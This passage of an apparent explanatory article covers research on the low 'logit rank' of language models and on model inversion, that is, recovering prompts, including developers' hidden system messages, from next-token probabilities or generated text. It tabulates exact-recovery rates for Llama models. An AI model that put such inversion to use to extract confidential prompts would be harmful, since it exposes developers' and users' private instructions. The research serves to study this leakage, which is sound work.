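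The follow-up therefore allows the learner to submit any text and receive the model's logits for the next token. The algorithm keeps a set of basis histories and test futures. It repeatedly checks whether combinations of the basis histories predict correctly on newly sampled futures, and adds any future on which they fail to the test set. At each position, only about d failures can occur, up to logarithmic factors, because each one adds a direction in the d-dimensional space that the earlier futures did not cover.

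The main theorem covers models that have low logit rank only approximately. A model has ε-approximate logit rank d if matrices of rank d match its logits with an average absolute error of at most ε. This average is over histories and futures drawn independently from the model's own text, with the last token of each chosen at random. For such a model, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and produces a model whose total variation distance from the original is bounded by a polynomial in ε, d, the vocabulary size and the length of the text.

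For the bound to be useful, ε must fall quickly as d grows, like 1 divided by a large power of d. In OLMo 2 1B, the measured error fell only as about d^(−0.1). At that rate, going from 5 dimensions to 500 would cut the error by 37 per cent. Even a bound of d × ε would get worse as d increased. Golowich and colleagues say their assumptions match the observations "up to the exponent", but the exponent determines whether the theorem guarantees anything about a real model.

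A simplified version of the algorithm produced readable text after learning from a small model trained on children's stories. With a rank of 4,000, it generated sentences about a baby bear and a big house.

### Dimensions and concepts

A low-dimensional vector needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise as a concept, partly because its coordinates are arbitrary. In the table of storms and actors, we described the disaster film review as half weather report and half film review. We could instead start from the weather report and the disaster film review, and describe the ordinary film review as twice the disaster film review minus the weather report. Both descriptions give identical predictions. In general, we can multiply φ(h) by any invertible matrix without changing the predictions, as long as we make the compensating change to ψ(f, z).

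The summary can also contain any kind of information. Twenty-one numbers can store a passcode, and in the example with secret positions, the useful summary is whether a hidden count is odd. That summary is as small as possible, but it isn't a topic or a task in any ordinary sense.

Some results suggest a connection with meaning. When Golowich and colleagues matched a history to the one with the closest row, the two often shared a subject or format. A fragment about an airstrip in Nigeria matched one about a Canadian air base, and one list of musicians matched another. Some pairs were odd, such as airline deregulation and green parties. The linear relationships between histories also stayed largely the same when the researchers replaced the futures with shuffled text or switched to a different trained model, so they are not specific to one network. Turning these relationships into identifiable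 concepts remains an open problem.

### Recovering prompts from probabilities

A summary that keeps only the topic and format should make it impossible to tell which of many similar prompts the model received. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, showed that real outputs often reveal much more. From a single next-token distribution of Llama 2 7B, they recovered 27 per cent of prompts word for word. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, also used the distributions for later tokens. The percentages of prompts recovered exactly were:

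| Model and type of prompt | From one distribution (2023) | From up to 64 distributions (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, general instructions | 23 | 51 |
| Llama 2 Chat, coding requests | 8 | 60 |
| Llama 2 Chat, conversational requests | 7 | 13 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, general instructions | not tested | 33 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, coding requests | not tested | 22 |
| Llama 3 Instruct, conversational requests | not tested | 5 |

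System messages, the hidden instructions that a developer places before a user's text, were much harder to recover than general instructions to the same model. Their reconstructions scored 34 to 38 out of 100 on word overlap, compared with 89 for general instructions.

These rates are only an indirect measure of how much information reaches the output. The recovery systems learned from about two million prompts, so they could fill in a predictable question from a few clues, and they did worse on most unfamiliar kinds of prompt. But a failed recovery doesn't show that the information was absent, because a better system might have found it. In theory, different prompts nearly always produce different final vectors, and therefore different distributions.

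The topic and format of a prompt seem to be the easiest parts to recover from the next-token distribution, and names the hardest. In one example from Morris and colleagues, a question about whether John Steinbeck won a Nobel Prize in the year he published *Of Mice and Men* was reconstructed as one about whether *The Catcher in the Rye* won a Pulitzer Prize in the year of its publication. The reconstruction had the right subject, structure and punctuation, but the wrong book, author and prize. Another question, about sit-and-go poker tournaments, became one about Texas hold'em.

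### Small differences that identify a prompt

The two sets of results are compatible because a prompt can leave a recognisable trace in the probabilities without much effect on the text. Morris and colleagues tested this by replacing one word in the first sentence of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym, then comparing the model's predictions before and after the change at increasing distances from the replaced word. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell towards zero with distance, but many of the probabilities still differed when compared bit by bit at 16-bit precision.

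KL divergence weights each token by its probability, so it can be tiny even when the probabilities of thousands of unlikely tokens have changed. Suppose 10,000 rare tokens have a combined probability of 0.001, and a detail in the prompt makes half of that probability mass 10 per cent more likely and the rest about 10 per cent less likely. The KL divergence is then about 0.0000045 nats. Someone who sees the exact probabilities could identify the detail from which tokens became more or less likely, but a reader with only sampled text would need about 220,000 tokens, on average, to gain one nat of evidence about it.

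A summary that omitted this detail would have almost no excess log loss. The low-rank approximations of real models have errors of tenths of a nat, tens of thousands of times larger than that excess, so they could easily lose such patterns. Golowich and colleagues also calculated their divergences only over the 50 most likely tokens for each future, which leaves out most of the vocabulary. The error measure in their follow-up gives every token equal weight, and small differences among rare tokens may be one reason the error falls so slowly. However, when they repeated the first analysis with 50 random tokens per future, the singular values fell at a similar rate, with an exponent of 0.527.

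Rare tokens can't explain all the recovered prompts. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) considers attackers who see no probabilities, only one or more generated texts. Nazir and colleagues report that an earlier method that uses only generated text recovered 21 per cent of general instructions to Llama 2 Chat word for word. The details of the prompt do change what the model writes in these cases because, as they point out, models tend to echo their prompts, with base models repeating them verbatim and chat models paraphrasing them.

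Those details may hardly affect the first token. One prompt that Morris and colleagues tried to recover asked for an essay on the importance of emotions in decision-making, and the reconstruction asked for one on the importance of empathy. Both essays could easily open with the same word, so the distribution over the first token does little to distinguish the two prompts. The essays would differ in content a few sentences later.
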